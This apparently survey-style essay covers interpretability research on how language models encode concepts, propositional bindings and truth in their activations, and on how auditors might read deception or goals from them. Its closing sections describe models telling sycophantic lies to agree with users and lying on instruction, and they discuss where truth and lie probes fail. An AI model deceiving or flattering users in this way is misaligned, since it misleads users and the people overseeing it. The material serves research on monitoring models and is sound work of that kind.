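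A more fundamental objection draws on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's argument that a system can represent something tacitly, through its dispositions to behave, without any internal item that stands for it. AlphaZero, a chess program that combines a neural network with a search through possible moves, may choose a move because the positions that follow it scored best in a long search. The program as a whole treats the move as better, but no separate state need represent why it is better. Some representation must be tacit, because a system that needed an explicit rule for every step would also need rules for applying those rules, and so on without end. A language model could similarly pursue a goal through many separate dispositions, without any direction that represents the goal.

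A defender of feature directions can concede that they don't capture everything a model represents. Steering and ablation show that models use many directions with recognisable contents, and an auditor who finds a direction for deception has learned something even if the list is incomplete. The defender can also restrict the claim to explicit representations in the activations, so that tacit knowledge is not a counterexample. This restriction is a reasonable definition but makes the claim less useful for safety, because a complete list of explicit contents could still omit a goal on which the model acts. Mallory, in *Formats of representation in large language models*, argues that we should allow for networks containing several kinds of representation in several formats. If they do, directions may be the right unit for only some contents.

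### Parts of meaning or places in a network

Grindrod (2026), in *Sparse Auto-Encoders and Holism about Large Language Models*, asks whether latents are the basic parts from which a language model builds the meanings of words. The alternative is holism, the view that a word gets its meaning from its relations to other words. Language models seem to support holism. This is because they place words with similar meanings close together, and two models with quite different axes can capture the same meanings as long as each word has the same neighbours. Latents seem to offer another explanation. Perhaps "king" means what it does because its vector combines features such as "masculine", "royal" and "leader".

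An SAE's ability to rebuild activation vectors from latents does not show that the latents are parts of what the vectors represent. Grindrod compares it to printing each English word on its own sheet of paper and cutting every sheet into ten columns. Many columns would be identical, so one could rebuild the words from a smaller stock of columns, but the columns would not be parts of the words' meanings.

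Actual latents also look unlike basic meanings. Grindrod examined the word "growing" in a sentence from *Moby-Dick*, using an SAE for a one-layer model. Four latents were noticeably active. By far the strongest was for forms of the word "grow", and the others were for words ending in "-ing", for words that make "me" or "myself" likely to follow, and for physical or bodily verbs. These latents describe the word's role in the sentence, but the first already contains nearly all of the word's meaning. Larger SAEs are even less likely to find a small set of basic meanings, because an SAE with millions of latents has more latents than the model has words. Grindrod concludes that latents are additional items in the same web of relations as words, with neighbours of their own.

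Latents have effects that fit their labels, an important difference that the comparison with paper columns leaves out. Clamping the addition latent made the model add, and a column of ink has no comparable effect. Grindrod accepts that successful steering shows a causal role. A defender of basic meanings could also blame the SAEs for merging features and hope that better methods will recover more general parts. Grindrod considers Matryoshka SAEs, which train some latents to be more general than others, but finds their labels still far from basic meanings. This is evidence that the latents found so far don't correspond to basic meanings, but it leaves open whether the model has more basic directions.

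Holism is compatible with single content, because a direction's relations to other directions could give it the same content on every input. But holism would make it riskier to label directions one at a time, because a label could accurately describe the texts that activate a latent and still omit the relations that give the latent its meaning.

Grindrod's own proposal requires the meaningful directions to be countable, so that each can be a separate point in the web. But there is always a third direction between any two, so if every direction had a meaning, there would be infinitely many meaningful directions. Grindrod replies that most of the directions in between mean nothing. For example, nobody expects a sensible concept halfway between "salt" and "air conditioning". This reply is plausible for most concepts, and the seven separate clusters for the days of the week fit it well. The curve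 for years is harder to explain this way, but Grindrod allows that some meanings are continuous, such as the height at which a person counts as tall.

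## How concepts are combined into propositions

One text says that Greg lives in Italy and Ana lives in Peru. Another says that Greg lives in Peru and Ana lives in Italy. If a network represented each text as the sum of its concept directions, both texts would produce the same vector:

greg + ana + italy + peru + 2 × lives-in.

The order of addition doesn't change the sum, so no decoder could tell from this vector who lives where. *Relational Composition in Neural Networks* (2024) describes sums as a good way to represent unordered sets of features, but these two texts contain the same set, so they have the same sum.

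Language models answer questions about such texts correctly, so their activations must also record which person goes with which country. Researchers call this binding. *On the Binding Problem in Artificial Neural Networks* (2020) adds that the parts must keep their identity when they combine, so that "Italy" is the same concept in both texts. Coverage would hold if a model recorded the pairing by giving "Greg lives in Italy" its own direction, but not if it recorded the pairing only by linking reusable parts.

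### The cost of separate directions

Suppose a model represents 1,000 people, 200 countries and 10 relations, such as "lives in" and "was born in". These 1,210 concepts can form 2 million propositions. If each proposition needs its own readout from a layer with 4,096 entries, the readouts take 2,000,000 × 4,096, or about 8.2 billion weights. That is more weights than Llama 3 8B has in total, and it covers only a single layer and a very small part of what people talk about. Readouts for the concepts alone would take about 5 million weights.

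By Vompa's formula, under the same assumptions as before, only about 3,200 dimensions are needed to hold all of these propositions and concepts. The difficulty is in learning the directions and then using them. If the training texts state 20,000 of the 2 million propositions, each country occurs in about 100 of them on average, which may be enough to learn a direction for it. But the other 99% of the propositions never occur. If the propositions' directions were unrelated to each other, what the network learned about "Greg lives in Italy" would not help it with "Ana lives in Italy".

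If each proposition had its own direction, later layers would need a separate connection for each of 1,000 people to infer that someone who lives in Italy probably speaks Italian. A model can also read about a person it has never encountered and answer questions about them without any further training in which it could learn a new direction.

These objections all assume that the directions for different propositions are unrelated. They are much weaker if a network can construct a proposition's direction from vectors for its parts.

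### A unit for each combination or for each attribute

*Distributed Representations* (Olah, 2023) compares several ways of combining concepts, using examples from the neuroscientist Simon Thorpe (1989). Suppose a network has to represent shapes in four colours and four forms. Thorpe's "local" code has one unit for each of the 16 combinations. His "semi-local" code has one unit for each colour and one for each form, eight in all, and represents a red circle by activating "red" and "circle". A dense code numbers the combinations in binary, which takes only four units.

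The local code can represent a red circle and a blue square together, because each combination of color and shape has its own unit. In the semi-local code, a red circle and a blue square would activate the same four units as a red square and a blue circle, just as the sum of concept directions was the same for both texts about Greg and Ana.

The codes also differ in what a later neuron can detect by comparing a weighted sum of its inputs with a threshold. With the local code, a neuron can respond to black circles and white triangles but not to black triangles or white circles. This is impossible with the semi-local code, because the weights for "black" and "circle" would have to add up to more than the threshold, and so would the weights for "white" and "triangle". Black triangles and white circles together use the same four weights, so the neuron would also respond to at least one of those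 shapes.

Probes can mislead about either code. A linear probe can find "red" in the local code by adding up the units for all red shapes, although Olah doubts that such a code has a feature for red. A probe can also find "red circle" in the semi-local code by checking that "red" and "circle" are both active, as long as each input contains only one shape. A successful probe for a proposition is therefore weak evidence that the proposition has its own direction, unless the test texts also contain the same concepts in other pairings.

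Olah uses the term "composition" for the reuse of separate features, and argues that composition and superposition compete for space. Four on-off units can represent either four features that combine freely or 16 items that appear only one at a time. A network can use both strategies if few features are active at once.

### Tensor products

In 1990 Paul Smolensky described a way of combining vectors that records which ones are paired. For example, it multiplies every entry of the vector for a country by every entry of the vector for a person, instead of adding the two vectors. The result is a matrix called their tensor product.

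Let Greg be (1, 0), Ana (0, 1), Italy (1, 2) and Peru (2, −1). We can leave out "lives in" because it is the same throughout. "Greg lives in Italy" becomes a matrix with the rows (1, 2) and (0, 0), and "Ana lives in Peru" becomes one with the rows (0, 0) and (2, −1). The sum of the matrices differs between the two texts, while the sum of the concept vectors is the same.

| Text | Sum of concept vectors | Sum of tensor products |
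|---|---|---|
| Greg in Italy, Ana in Peru | (4, 2) | rows (1, 2) and (2, −1) |
| Greg in Peru, Ana in Italy | (4, 2) | rows (2, −1) and (1, 2) |

Multiplying the matrix by Greg's vector gives the vector for where Greg lives. The product takes the first row once and the second row zero times, which gives (1, 2), or Italy, for the first text and (2, −1), or Peru, for the second. If the vectors for people overlap, separate vectors are needed to read the matrix. Zhang and McCoy (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, note that these exist as long as the vectors for people are linearly independent, meaning that none is a weighted sum of the others.

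Writing the rows one after another turns each matrix into an ordinary activation vector, (1, 2, 2, −1) for the first text and (2, −1, 1, 2) for the second. "Greg lives in Italy" has the direction (1, 2, 0, 0), whose dot product with the activation vector is 5 for the first text and 0 for the second. A network that used tensor products would therefore satisfy coverage, at least literally. But the network would not have to learn each direction separately, since a single rule would generate all 200,000 of them from 1,200 vectors for people and countries.

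Combining concepts with outer products takes many dimensions. Linearly independent vectors for 1,000 people need 1,000 dimensions, and combining them with country vectors of only eight entries gives matrices with 8,000 entries. A layer with 4,096 dimensions could hold the products of 64-dimensional person vectors and 64-dimensional country vectors if it tolerated some interference. With relations as a third factor, each vector could have only 16 dimensions.

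Zhang and McCoy tested how well the formula describes real activations. They gave several models sentences such as "the actor will see the chef", built from 77 occupations and five verbs. For language models, they used the activation vector at the full stop. They approximated each vector by adding three products, which paired "actor" with subject, "see" with verb and "chef" with object, and applying a fitted linear map to the sum. The approximations explained over 90% of the variance in models designed to embed sentences and over 60% in Qwen3-8B, OLMo2-13B and GPT-OSS-20B. In small recurrent networks that copied or reversed lists of numbers, replacing the real vectors with the approximations still gave the right output 99.97% of the time.

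The reusable parts here are items such as "chef as object", and the formula contains no term for the whole proposition. In ModernBERT, one of the embedding models, replacing the subject shifted the vector in nearly the same direction in analogous sentences (average cosine 0.89), which would be surprising if each sentence had an unrelated direction. The results for the language models are less conclusive, because the variance that the formula missed could include directions for particular combinations. Each sentence also stated only one proposition. If one vector represented two such sentences, knowing all the subjects and objects would not show who saw whom.

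### Tags that link a person to a country

A transformer has an activation vector at every position in the text, so it does not have to put everything into one vector. *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?* (Feng and Steinhardt, 2023) studied how models use these vectors. A typical text said that Alice lives in the capital city of France and Bob lives in the capital city of Thailand, and the model had to name Bob's city.

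They propose that the model adds a tag, called a binding vector, to each name and country. The activation at "Alice" is then a vector for Alice plus a tag for the first pair, and the activation at "France" is a vector for France plus a matching tag. "Bob" and "Thailand" carry tags for the second pair. The model answers the question with the country whose tag matches Bob's.

To test this, Feng and Steinhardt estimated the difference between the two tags by averaging over 500 samples with different names and countries, so that the contents cancelled out. They then swapped the tags on the two countries by adding the difference to the first and subtracting it from the second. In LLaMA 30B, the share of answers that agreed with the text fell from at least 99% to at most 3%, because the model now put Alice in Bangkok and Bob in Paris. Swapping the tags on the names had the same effect. Swapping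 both made the pairs match again, and accuracy returned to at least 97%. Random vectors of the same size had almost no effect.

The tags also work across subjects. In texts with three pairs, tags estimated from sentences about people's favourite fruit gave 80% accuracy on the question about cities, compared with 88% for tags estimated from the city task itself and 33% for guessing. A tag therefore seems to mean something like "belongs to the first pair", whatever the pair is about.

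This is evidence against coverage. The proposition "Alice lives in France" influenced the model's answer, and one can decode it by comparing the vectors at two positions, but neither vector needs to contain a direction for the whole proposition. When Feng and Steinhardt replaced the activation at "France" with one from a text about someone else's country, the model assigned the new country to Alice, so any information the new activation still carried about the other person had little influence.

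Models do not always bind this way. On a multiple-choice task, Feng and Steinhardt found that a model stored the letter of each option directly in the activations at the option's text, without a shared tag. *Mixing Mechanisms* (2025) reports that retrieval by position becomes unreliable for the middle items of a long list, and that models combine it with two other mechanisms. It also reports that models gather information about a whole group of entities at the last one mentioned. The activation at "France" might therefore hold something closer to the full proposition, at least in longer texts.

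An experiment in which models exchanged facts without text supports the idea that concept directions are reusable. In *Share the Symbol, Not the Vector*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) wrote a direction for "red" or "sweet" into prompt positions reserved for one of two objects. They used the same "red" direction for either object, so only the position showed which one was red. The model then answered questions about both objects' attributes, and answered again after the researchers swapped one attribute between the objects. A trial counted as successful only if all four answers were correct. Success rates ranged from 72% to 98% across 25 pairings of sending and receiving models, but fell to at most 4.4% when the researchers assigned each word a different word's direction.

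These directions worked best in early layers, where they resemble the input words, and mostly failed in the middle layers of smaller models. The experiment therefore shows that reusable parts are enough for a model to start with, but it does not rule out that later layers construct a direction for the combination.

### Reading out propositions by matching tags

Feng, Russell and Steinhardt (2024), in *Monitoring Latent World States in Language Models with Propositional Probes*, used the tags to develop a method for decoding propositions. They worked with Tulu 2 13B, a version of Llama 2. Each text they used gave the country, occupation and favourite food of two people, and so stated six propositions.

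The method starts with four linear probes, for names, countries, occupations and foods. At each position, a probe projects the activation vector onto a separate direction for every possible value, such as "Italy" or "Peru". It outputs the value with the largest projection, or nothing if no projection reaches a threshold. The result is a list of concepts and their positions, without information about which concepts go together.

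To find the part of the activations that contains the tags, the researchers took texts with two name-country pairs and moved both tags to their midpoint, so that the model could only guess who lived where. They calculated which small changes to the activations for a name and a country, made together, would most improve the model's answers. Fifty of the 5,120 dimensions were enough to capture these changes. The similarity of two activation vectors within these dimensions measures how strongly the model binds them. For each country, occupation and food in the text, the method picks the name most similar to it within these dimensions and outputs the pair as a proposition.

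On simple template sentences, the method decoded all six propositions correctly in 97% of texts. The researchers also used GPT-3.5 to rewrite the texts as short stories and translate the stories into Spanish, and they did not retrain the probes for these versions. A less strict score divides the number of correctly decoded propositions by the number of distinct propositions in the correct and decoded lists combined.

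| Texts | All six correct | Overlap score | Overlap score when asking the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Templates | 97% | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Short stories | 55% | 0.90 | 0.98 |
| Stories in Spanish | 26% | 0.78 | 0.78 |

Much of the loss on Spanish texts came from the concept probes, since the food probe was fully correct on only 58% of those texts. The tags were still essential. When the researchers replaced the 50 dimensions with random ones, the overlap score on templates fell to 0.33, about the score expected from finding every concept and then guessing whom it belonged to. Such guessing would get three of the six propositions right and add three false ones, giving an overlap of 3/9.

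The method does more than predict the model's answers, because the activations preserved the pairings in the text even when the answers did not. After the model was instructed to "Always answer the opposite", its answers about the template texts scored 0.49, but the propositions decoded from its activations still scored 0.99.

But the probes never decode the relation. Feng and colleagues infer it from the kind of concept, so any country paired with Greg is recorded as the country he lives in. A text saying that Greg had left Italy would presumably also produce "Greg lives in Italy". In texts about three people, the similarity measure also failed to separate the second and third clearly.

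### A grid of people and relations

Tags for pairs are not enough if a text gives two cities for the same person. For example, Sean comes from Phoenix and lives in Perm, while Jose was born in Austin and lives in Berlin. Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2026) studied such texts in Llama 3 8B and Qwen3 8B in *Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models*. They numbered the people and the relations in order of appearance, so Berlin belongs to person 2 and relation 2. They then fitted a linear model that predicted both numbers from the activation at the city's name.

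Two to five dimensions were enough to predict the numbers almost perfectly. When plotted in the best two dimensions, the activations formed a rough grid, with people along one direction and relations along the other. Dai and colleagues then moved the activation at "Berlin" around this plane and asked the model where Jose lives. The model's score for Berlin was highest when the activation was in the cell for person 2 and relation 2, and decreased smoothly outside it. Disturbing activations within the plane made the answers much less accurate, while equal disturbances in random directions had little effect.

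The grid records the relation, which the propositional probes could not read, but its cells do not correspond to propositions. Cell (2, 2) means "what the second relation assigns to the second person". In this text that gives "Jose lives in Berlin", and in another it might give "the brush was designed in France". The cell violates single content if we read it as standing for propositions, and its content isn't propositional if we read it as a place in a structure. We get a proposition only by combining the cell with the word at that position and the people and relations that the text has numbered.

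### Described situations

Propositions that a text implies but doesn't state also matter. If a chest contains only a key and you pick up the key, the chest is empty. *Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models* (Li, Nye and Andreas, 2021) tests whether two older language models, BART and T5, represent such propositions. The texts came from a game about rooms and objects and from a series of instructions for pouring coloured liquids between beakers.

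Each proposition's vector was the average of the same model's activations on a short sentence such as "the chest is empty". In the room game, a probe used a learned linear map to compare this vector with the activations at the mentions of the chest and classify the proposition as true, false or unknown. With T5, the probe got every proposition right for 96.9% of objects and pairs of objects, and for 53.8% of complete situations. Always choosing the most frequent answer gave 81.8% and 1.8%. The probe did worse on the beakers, getting 75.5% of them and 14.3% of complete situations right.

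The activations also affected what the models wrote. In one text the first beaker ended up empty, and in another the second did. The researchers took the activations for the second beaker from the second text and substituted them into the activations for the first text, producing a combination neither text described. After this change, 75% of T5's next instructions were consistent with both beakers being empty, compared with 38% and 29% for the original texts.

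In effect, this probe has a direction for each proposition, but it computes the direction from a sentence instead of learning each one separately. Position in the text also often supplies part of the content. In the beaker texts, the contents of one beaker were almost impossible to read from the description of another, so position identifies the beaker and the same direction for "contains one unit of red" can be used for all of them.

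A model may not store a complete description of a situation in any one vector. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (2026) used texts about objects moving between seven boxes. In Llama 3.1 70B, probes could not consistently read the contents of all the boxes from the activations at the final token. The model could still answer a question about one box by retrieving information from the relevant earlier positions.

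### The Othello board

The best case for one direction per proposition comes from a network that plays Othello, a two-player board game. Each move places a disc on one of 64 squares and turns over the opponent's discs that it traps. OthelloGPT is a small transformer trained on 20 million lists of moves to predict legal next moves, without being given the board state. *Emergent World Representations* (2022) used probes to test whether it represented the board anyway. Nonlinear probes recovered whether a square was black, white or empty well, but linear probes did not.

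*Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) found that the network instead represents whether a disc belongs to the player whose turn it is. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) reports that linear probes using the labels "mine", "yours" and "empty" reached 99.5% accuracy by the sixth of eight layers.

*How High Is 0.6?* (2026) confirms the contrast. Its linear probe for black and white was right 74.5% of the time, which is worse than assigning each disc the color of the player who placed it and ignoring all later flips. The linear probe for "mine" and "yours" reached 98.6%. "Black disc on e4" therefore has no direction of its own. It is true if the disc is mine on black's turn or yours on white's turn, and no single linear readout can select that pattern from separate attributes, just as none can select black circles and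 white triangles.

With the better labels, there are 64 × 3 = 192 propositions such as "e4 holds a disc of the player to move", and each has a direction. (Each proposition is about whichever board is in play, so, like "there is an error here", it may not have a single content.) The network also uses these directions. Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (*Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, 2026) changed the state of one or more squares by adding the corresponding directions, and the network predicted the legal moves for the altered board with almost no errors.

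Othello has several properties that texts about people and countries lack, and these avoid nearly all the drawbacks of using a separate direction for each proposition. The list of propositions is short and never changes, and no game introduces a new relation between squares. The layer has 512 dimensions for 192 directions, so it doesn't need superposition. Almost every game provides examples for almost every square, and all the squares can matter for the next move.

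Even here, the directions may not be independent. Lee and colleagues trained a probe that builds all 192 directions from one vector for each square, one for each of the three states, and a shared map that combines them as a tensor product. It achieved 99% accuracy with 56,582 learned parameters, while separate linear probes need 98,304. The square vectors also reflected the board's rows and columns, although the probe's design didn't require this.

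The probe still used 52 dimensions to distinguish 64 squares, so it reduced the number of dimensions only modestly. A version with 64 dimensions matched the separately trained directions almost perfectly, but with that many it could have matched any set of directions for the squares. The result shows that separate directions and shared parts are compatible descriptions of the same activations, but it is only limited evidence that the network itself builds the directions from parts.

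### Who did what to whom

"The model plans to deceive its user" and "the user plans to deceive the model" involve the same concepts with the roles reversed. In *A Bag of Concepts?*, Dawlah, McMillin and colleagues (2026) tested where current language models represent this difference. They used sentences about pairs such as a doctor and a nurse, where either could be the agent (the one who acts). They varied the grammar and whether the agent came first or second, so word order alone did not reveal the role.

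Linear probes were trained to read the role from the activation vector at the end of the sentence, and then from parts of that vector. One part consisted of at most 16 directions from the Jacobian lens, which associates each direction with a single word. The control was a random subspace with the same number of dimensions.

| Source of the reading | Qwen3.6 27B | Gemma 3 12B | Gemma 3 27B |
|---|---|---|---|
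| Full activation vector | 98.9% | 97.5% | 97.8% |
| Everything except the word directions | 98.4% | 94.9% | 97.4% |
| Random subspace | 64.3% | 58.9% | 59.0% |
| Word directions | 58.7% | 57.3% | 57.4% |

The full vector distinguishes the roles almost perfectly, where guessing would be right 50% of the time. The part that is easiest for people to read does worse than a random part of the same size, and nonlinear probes did not eliminate this difference. An auditor who saw only the words "model", "user" and "deceive" could not tell whether the model was deceiving the user or the user was deceiving the model.

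The word directions may still play some part in binding. When Dawlah and colleagues removed the ten most active word directions at the position of the doctor or nurse, the larger Gemma model's accuracy on roles fell from 99% to 74%, but it still answered 92% of control questions about professions correctly. They found no comparable effect in Qwen, and in the smaller Gemma model the control answers got worse too. Their attempt to change the roles by steering was inconclusive because a check on the editing method failed in all three models.

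High accuracy on the full vector doesn't mean there is one direction for "agent". Probes trained on two of the pairs and tested on a third did worse than chance at the end of the sentence, a result Dawlah and colleagues attribute to how the test was set up. At the position of the person's own name, where it makes more sense to ask about that person's role, accuracy on new pairs was only 59% to 64%.

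Tensor products would help to explain why reading from the end of the sentence does not carry over from one pair to another. In a tensor product, "doctor as agent" and "driver as agent" have different directions, which are nearly perpendicular if the vectors for "doctor" and "driver" are. The direction for "doctor as agent" should still work when the doctor treats somebody new, whereas a direction for the whole proposition "the doctor treated the nurse" should not. The experiment could not separate these possibilities because its three main pairs have no member in common. The similar shifts that Zhang and McCoy found in ModernBERT are a reason to expect directions like "doctor as agent", which can be reused across propositions.

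## Truth directions and the difference between representing and believing

A model reading a novel in which Greg lives in Italy has to represent the proposition that Greg lives in Italy to follow the story, but it need not believe it. Feng and colleagues decoded propositions like this from activations, but their probes recover whatever the text states, so decoding a proposition does not show whether the model believes it. The attitude condition requires evidence that the model takes the proposition to be true.

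Researchers have mostly looked for belief in a truth direction that many propositions share. Activation vectors for true and false statements separate along such a direction, whatever the statements are about. Suppose the projection onto it is 3 for both "Paris is in France" and "the Spanish word 'uno' means 'one'". That value may indicate that the model treats both statements as true, but it can't be used to identify which one the model was reading. A truth direction therefore does not correspond to a single proposition. If models have a truth direction, they represent the content of a proposition separately from their attitude towards it, and an auditor needs to find both and determine which content the attitude applies to.

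A truth value's position in the text may link it to a particular statement. In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) gave LLaMA 2 13B a prompt that ended with the false claim that Chicago is in Canada and asked for a verdict. They then replaced activation vectors, one position and layer at a time, with those from a prompt about Toronto, for which the claim is true. Replacements at the city's name and the prompt's final position changed the verdict, as expected, but so did replacements at the statement's last word and full stop. A truth value at a full stop would naturally belong to the sentence that has just ended.

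### Three ways to find a truth direction

The simplest method for finding a truth direction takes the average activation vector for true statements and subtracts the average for false ones. Another is logistic regression, which fits a vector w and a constant b so that σ(w·x + b) is close to 1 when the activation vector x comes from a true statement and close to 0 when it comes from a false one. The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1.

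Difference of means and logistic regression can give different directions. Suppose that a two-dimensional layer writes truth along (1, 0), with strength 1 for true statements and −1 for false ones. It also writes an unrelated feature along (0.8, 0.6), with strengths that range from −1 to 1 in both groups. The unrelated feature averages out, so the difference of means is (2, 0), which points along the representation vector for truth. Logistic regression approaches the direction that leaves the widest gap between the groups, which is the probe vector (0.6, −0.8). The gap is 1.2 along this direction and only 0.4 along (1, 0), because (0.6, −0.8) is at right angles to the unrelated feature. Marks and Tegmark found that difference-of-means directions classified new kinds of statement about as well as the alternatives and had more effect on the model's outputs, which is consistent with this example.

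Both methods need people to label the statements, so they can't be trained on questions whose answers nobody knows. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, tried to do without labels by relying on logic. They turned each yes-or-no question into two texts, x⁺ with the answer "yes" and x⁻ with the answer "no". From each activation vector they subtracted the average of its group, so that the words "yes" and "no" would not themselves separate the texts. They then trained a linear probe, whose output p lies between 0 and 1, to minimise

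[p(x⁺) − (1 − p(x⁻))]² + min(p(x⁺), p(x⁻))².

The first term, the consistency loss, is 0 when the two probabilities add up to 1, as they should for a statement and its negation. A probe could meet this condition by always outputting 0.5, so the second term rewards confidence. The total loss is 0 + 0.25 = 0.25 for outputs of 0.5 and 0.5, 0 + 0.01 = 0.01 for 0.9 and 0.1, and 0.64 + 0.81 = 1.45 for 0.9 and 0.9. The loss does not determine which end of the direction means "true", so Burns and colleagues chose whichever gave the higher accuracy.

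Across five models and ten datasets, the method answered 71.2% of questions correctly, compared with 67.2% for asking the models directly and 83.7% for logistic regression with labels. In one model, adding wrongly answered questions to the start of the prompt lowered the accuracy of the model's own answers from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the probe's accuracy stayed at about 83%. A measure of belief should be stable in this way, because wrong answers to earlier questions give no reason to change a belief about the next one.

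Marks and Tegmark then argued for truth directions using simpler, unambiguous statements. They also checked that the direction did not just separate likely text from unlikely text. After "The city of Paris is not in", LLaMA 2 70B assigns "France" the highest probability of any country, although it makes the sentence false. True and false statements still separated in datasets like this, where true statements tended to be less probable. Interventions along the direction made the model treat false statements as true and vice versa.

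### Negated statements

Researchers usually score truth directions by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. In *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction*, Vicidomini (2026) explains it as the probability that a randomly chosen true statement scores higher than a randomly chosen false one, with ties counting as one half. If two true statements score 3 and 1 and two false ones score 2 and 0, the true statement scores higher in three of the four true-false pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1. A value near 0 means that the direction separates the statements well but gives the false ones higher scores.

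Some early probes did badly on negated statements. Herrmann and Levinstein tested probes that Azaria and Mitchell had trained on statements such as "Paris is the capital of France". On a set of common facts, adding negated statements reduced accuracy from over 80% to between 40% and 60%, even when the probes had seen other negated sentences in training. The probes had found a feature that coincided with truth only in statements without negation. Marks and Tegmark suggest that this feature could be close association, as between "Beijing" and "China", which is present in true affirmative statements about cities and in false negated ones.

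Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, replied that a general truth direction exists but that training on affirmative statements mixes it with a second one. They approximate the activation vector of a statement as

μ + τt_G + τpt_P,

where μ is the average for the topic. τ is 1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, and p is 1 for affirmative statements and −1 for negated ones. The vector t_G is the general truth direction, and t_P is a direction whose sign depends on the negation.

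| Statement | True or false | Sign along t_G | Sign along t_P |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | True | + | + |
| Paris is in Japan | False | − | − |
| Paris is not in Japan | True | + | − |
| Paris is not in France | False | − | + |

A probe trained only on affirmative statements learns the direction t_G + t_P, because t_G and t_P always have the same sign on those statements. True and false negated statements differ along t_G − t_P. The dot product of the two directions is |t_G|² − |t_P|², so the probe can't separate true from false negated statements if t_G and t_P are equally long, and it ranks false ones above true ones if t_P is longer. Vicidomini found a clear reversal in Qwen2.5 1.5B, where an affirmative direction had an AUROC of 0.981 on affirmative statements and 0.079 on negated ones. The general direction reached 0.954 on the negated ones.

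In the table, the sign for t_P is positive whenever Paris is in the country named, whether the sentence affirms or denies it. So t_P may track the truth of the claim inside the negation, or just the association between city and country, while t_G tracks the truth of the whole sentence.

In LLaMA 3 8B, t_G had an AUROC of 0.98 on affirmative and negated statements together. It also worked on German translations and on statements joined by "and" or "or", neither of which Bürger and colleagues had used to find it. With a small correction for negation, it distinguished lies from honest replies in role-playing scenarios with 94% accuracy, although the test had only 104 clear cases. But after the researchers removed both t_G and t_P from the activations, a new probe still separated true from false statements about cities. That probe failed on other topics, so the model also had at least one narrower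 direction that correlated with truth.

### Layers, tasks and instructions

Bürger and colleagues studied one layer per model. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, repeated the analysis at every layer of Llama 3.1 8B. At layer 7, t_P explained about 38% of the truth-related variance and t_G about 10%. At layer 12, which Bürger and colleagues had used in a similar model, each explained about a third. In later layers, t_G dominated and t_P's share shrank. The two-dimensional picture may describe a transition, in which the model first represents whether the city and country go together and then incorporates "not". Consistent with this, a probe trained on affirmative statements ranked negated ones almost exactly backwards at layers 4 to 10 but worked on them in the middle layers.

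An auditor who chose layer 7 because the probe was nearly perfect on affirmative statements would misread every denial.

Directions also transferred poorly to statements that take several steps to check. A probe trained on claims about exactly how many of two cities are in a certain country had an AUROC of only 0.57 on the same kind of claim about five cities. A probe trained on the five-city claims reached 0.82, so the activations did contain information about which claims were correct, and the direction from the two-city claims missed it. A belief direction should be uninformative where the model has no opinion. The 0.82 makes that a less likely explanation for the low score, although Poulis and colleagues did not examine the models' answers.

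The directions also changed when the prompt first asked whether a statement was correct. For simple facts, the best directions with the question were almost perpendicular to those for the same statements without it. Differently worded questions gave similar directions. Reading a sentence and judging it may therefore produce different activation patterns, and an auditor who monitors ordinary text will mostly see those produced by reading.

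### Other features that pass for truth

The consistency loss has a more basic problem. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) prove in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* that a probe can reach zero loss by tracking any yes-or-no property of the question, such as whether it contains an even number of letters. Let h be 1 if the question has the property and 0 otherwise, and let the probe output h for x⁺ and 1 − h for x⁻. The two outputs always add up to 1, and one of them is always 0, so both terms of the loss are zero. A linear probe may not be able to compute every such property, but the loss does not favour truth over those the probe can compute.

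This happened in their experiments with Chinchilla 70B. They gave the model film reviews, each followed by a verdict, "positive" or "negative", and then a random word, "banana" or "shed". Many of the probes identified the random word perfectly, and their accuracy on the reviews fell to chance. In another version, the prompt included a line such as "Alice thinks it is positive", and the probes learned Alice's opinion instead of the correct verdict. Even when the prompt only described Alice's general views, nearly half of the probes learned her opinion where those views applied. These probes differed from the others only in their random starting values.

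A direction that tracks a character's opinion, such as Alice's, matters more for the attitude condition than one that tracks an irrelevant word such as "banana". A model has to represent what Alice believes to predict what she will say. Her beliefs are as consistent under negation as the model's own, so consistency alone cannot distinguish her beliefs from the model's.

Supposition is another attitude that could be mistaken for belief. To judge whether an argument is valid, one supposes its premises are true and asks whether the conclusion follows. "Some dogs are cats" follows from "all canines are cats" and "all canines are dogs", although nobody should believe it. Bertolazzi, Pezzelle and Bernardi (2025), in *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility*, gave models valid and invalid arguments with true and false conclusions. Without step-by-step reasoning, Qwen2.5 32B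 recognised all the valid arguments with true conclusions as valid, but only 61% of those with false conclusions.

The activations also mixed validity with truth. In two models, the difference-of-means directions for "valid" and "true" had an average cosine of 0.53 to 0.64, compared with at most 0.13 between "valid" and the directions for two unrelated yes-or-no judgements, so a shared preference for answering "yes" does not fully explain the overlap. Adding the "true" direction could make a model call an invalid argument valid, and adding the "valid" direction could make it call a false statement true. An auditor who sees activity along either direction should be careful about concluding that the model believes the statement, because the model may only have judged that it follows from something else.

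### A spectrum from general to specific

By 2026, some researchers had reported truth directions that worked across many subjects, and others had reported directions that failed when the subject changed. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) propose in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* that both findings are right, because models have truth directions at every level of generality.

Ying and colleagues collected five kinds of statements: true by definition, empirical, logical, fictional and ethical. One fictional truth was that Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor. They also built two sets of lies. For the first, they asked the model science questions from a standard test, then asked again with a biography in which the user claimed expertise and stated an answer. If the model abandoned its original answer to agree with the user, they counted this as a sycophantic lie. The comparison cases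 had the same question and biography, but the user favoured a different answer and the model kept its own. For the second set, called expectation-inverted, a prompt told the model to pretend to be a dishonest person. They labelled true statements as the lies in this set, because a true statement violates what the user asked for.

In Llama 3.3 70B, probes trained on any one of the five kinds of truth transferred well to the other four, but scored only about 0.55 on sycophantic and expectation-inverted lies.

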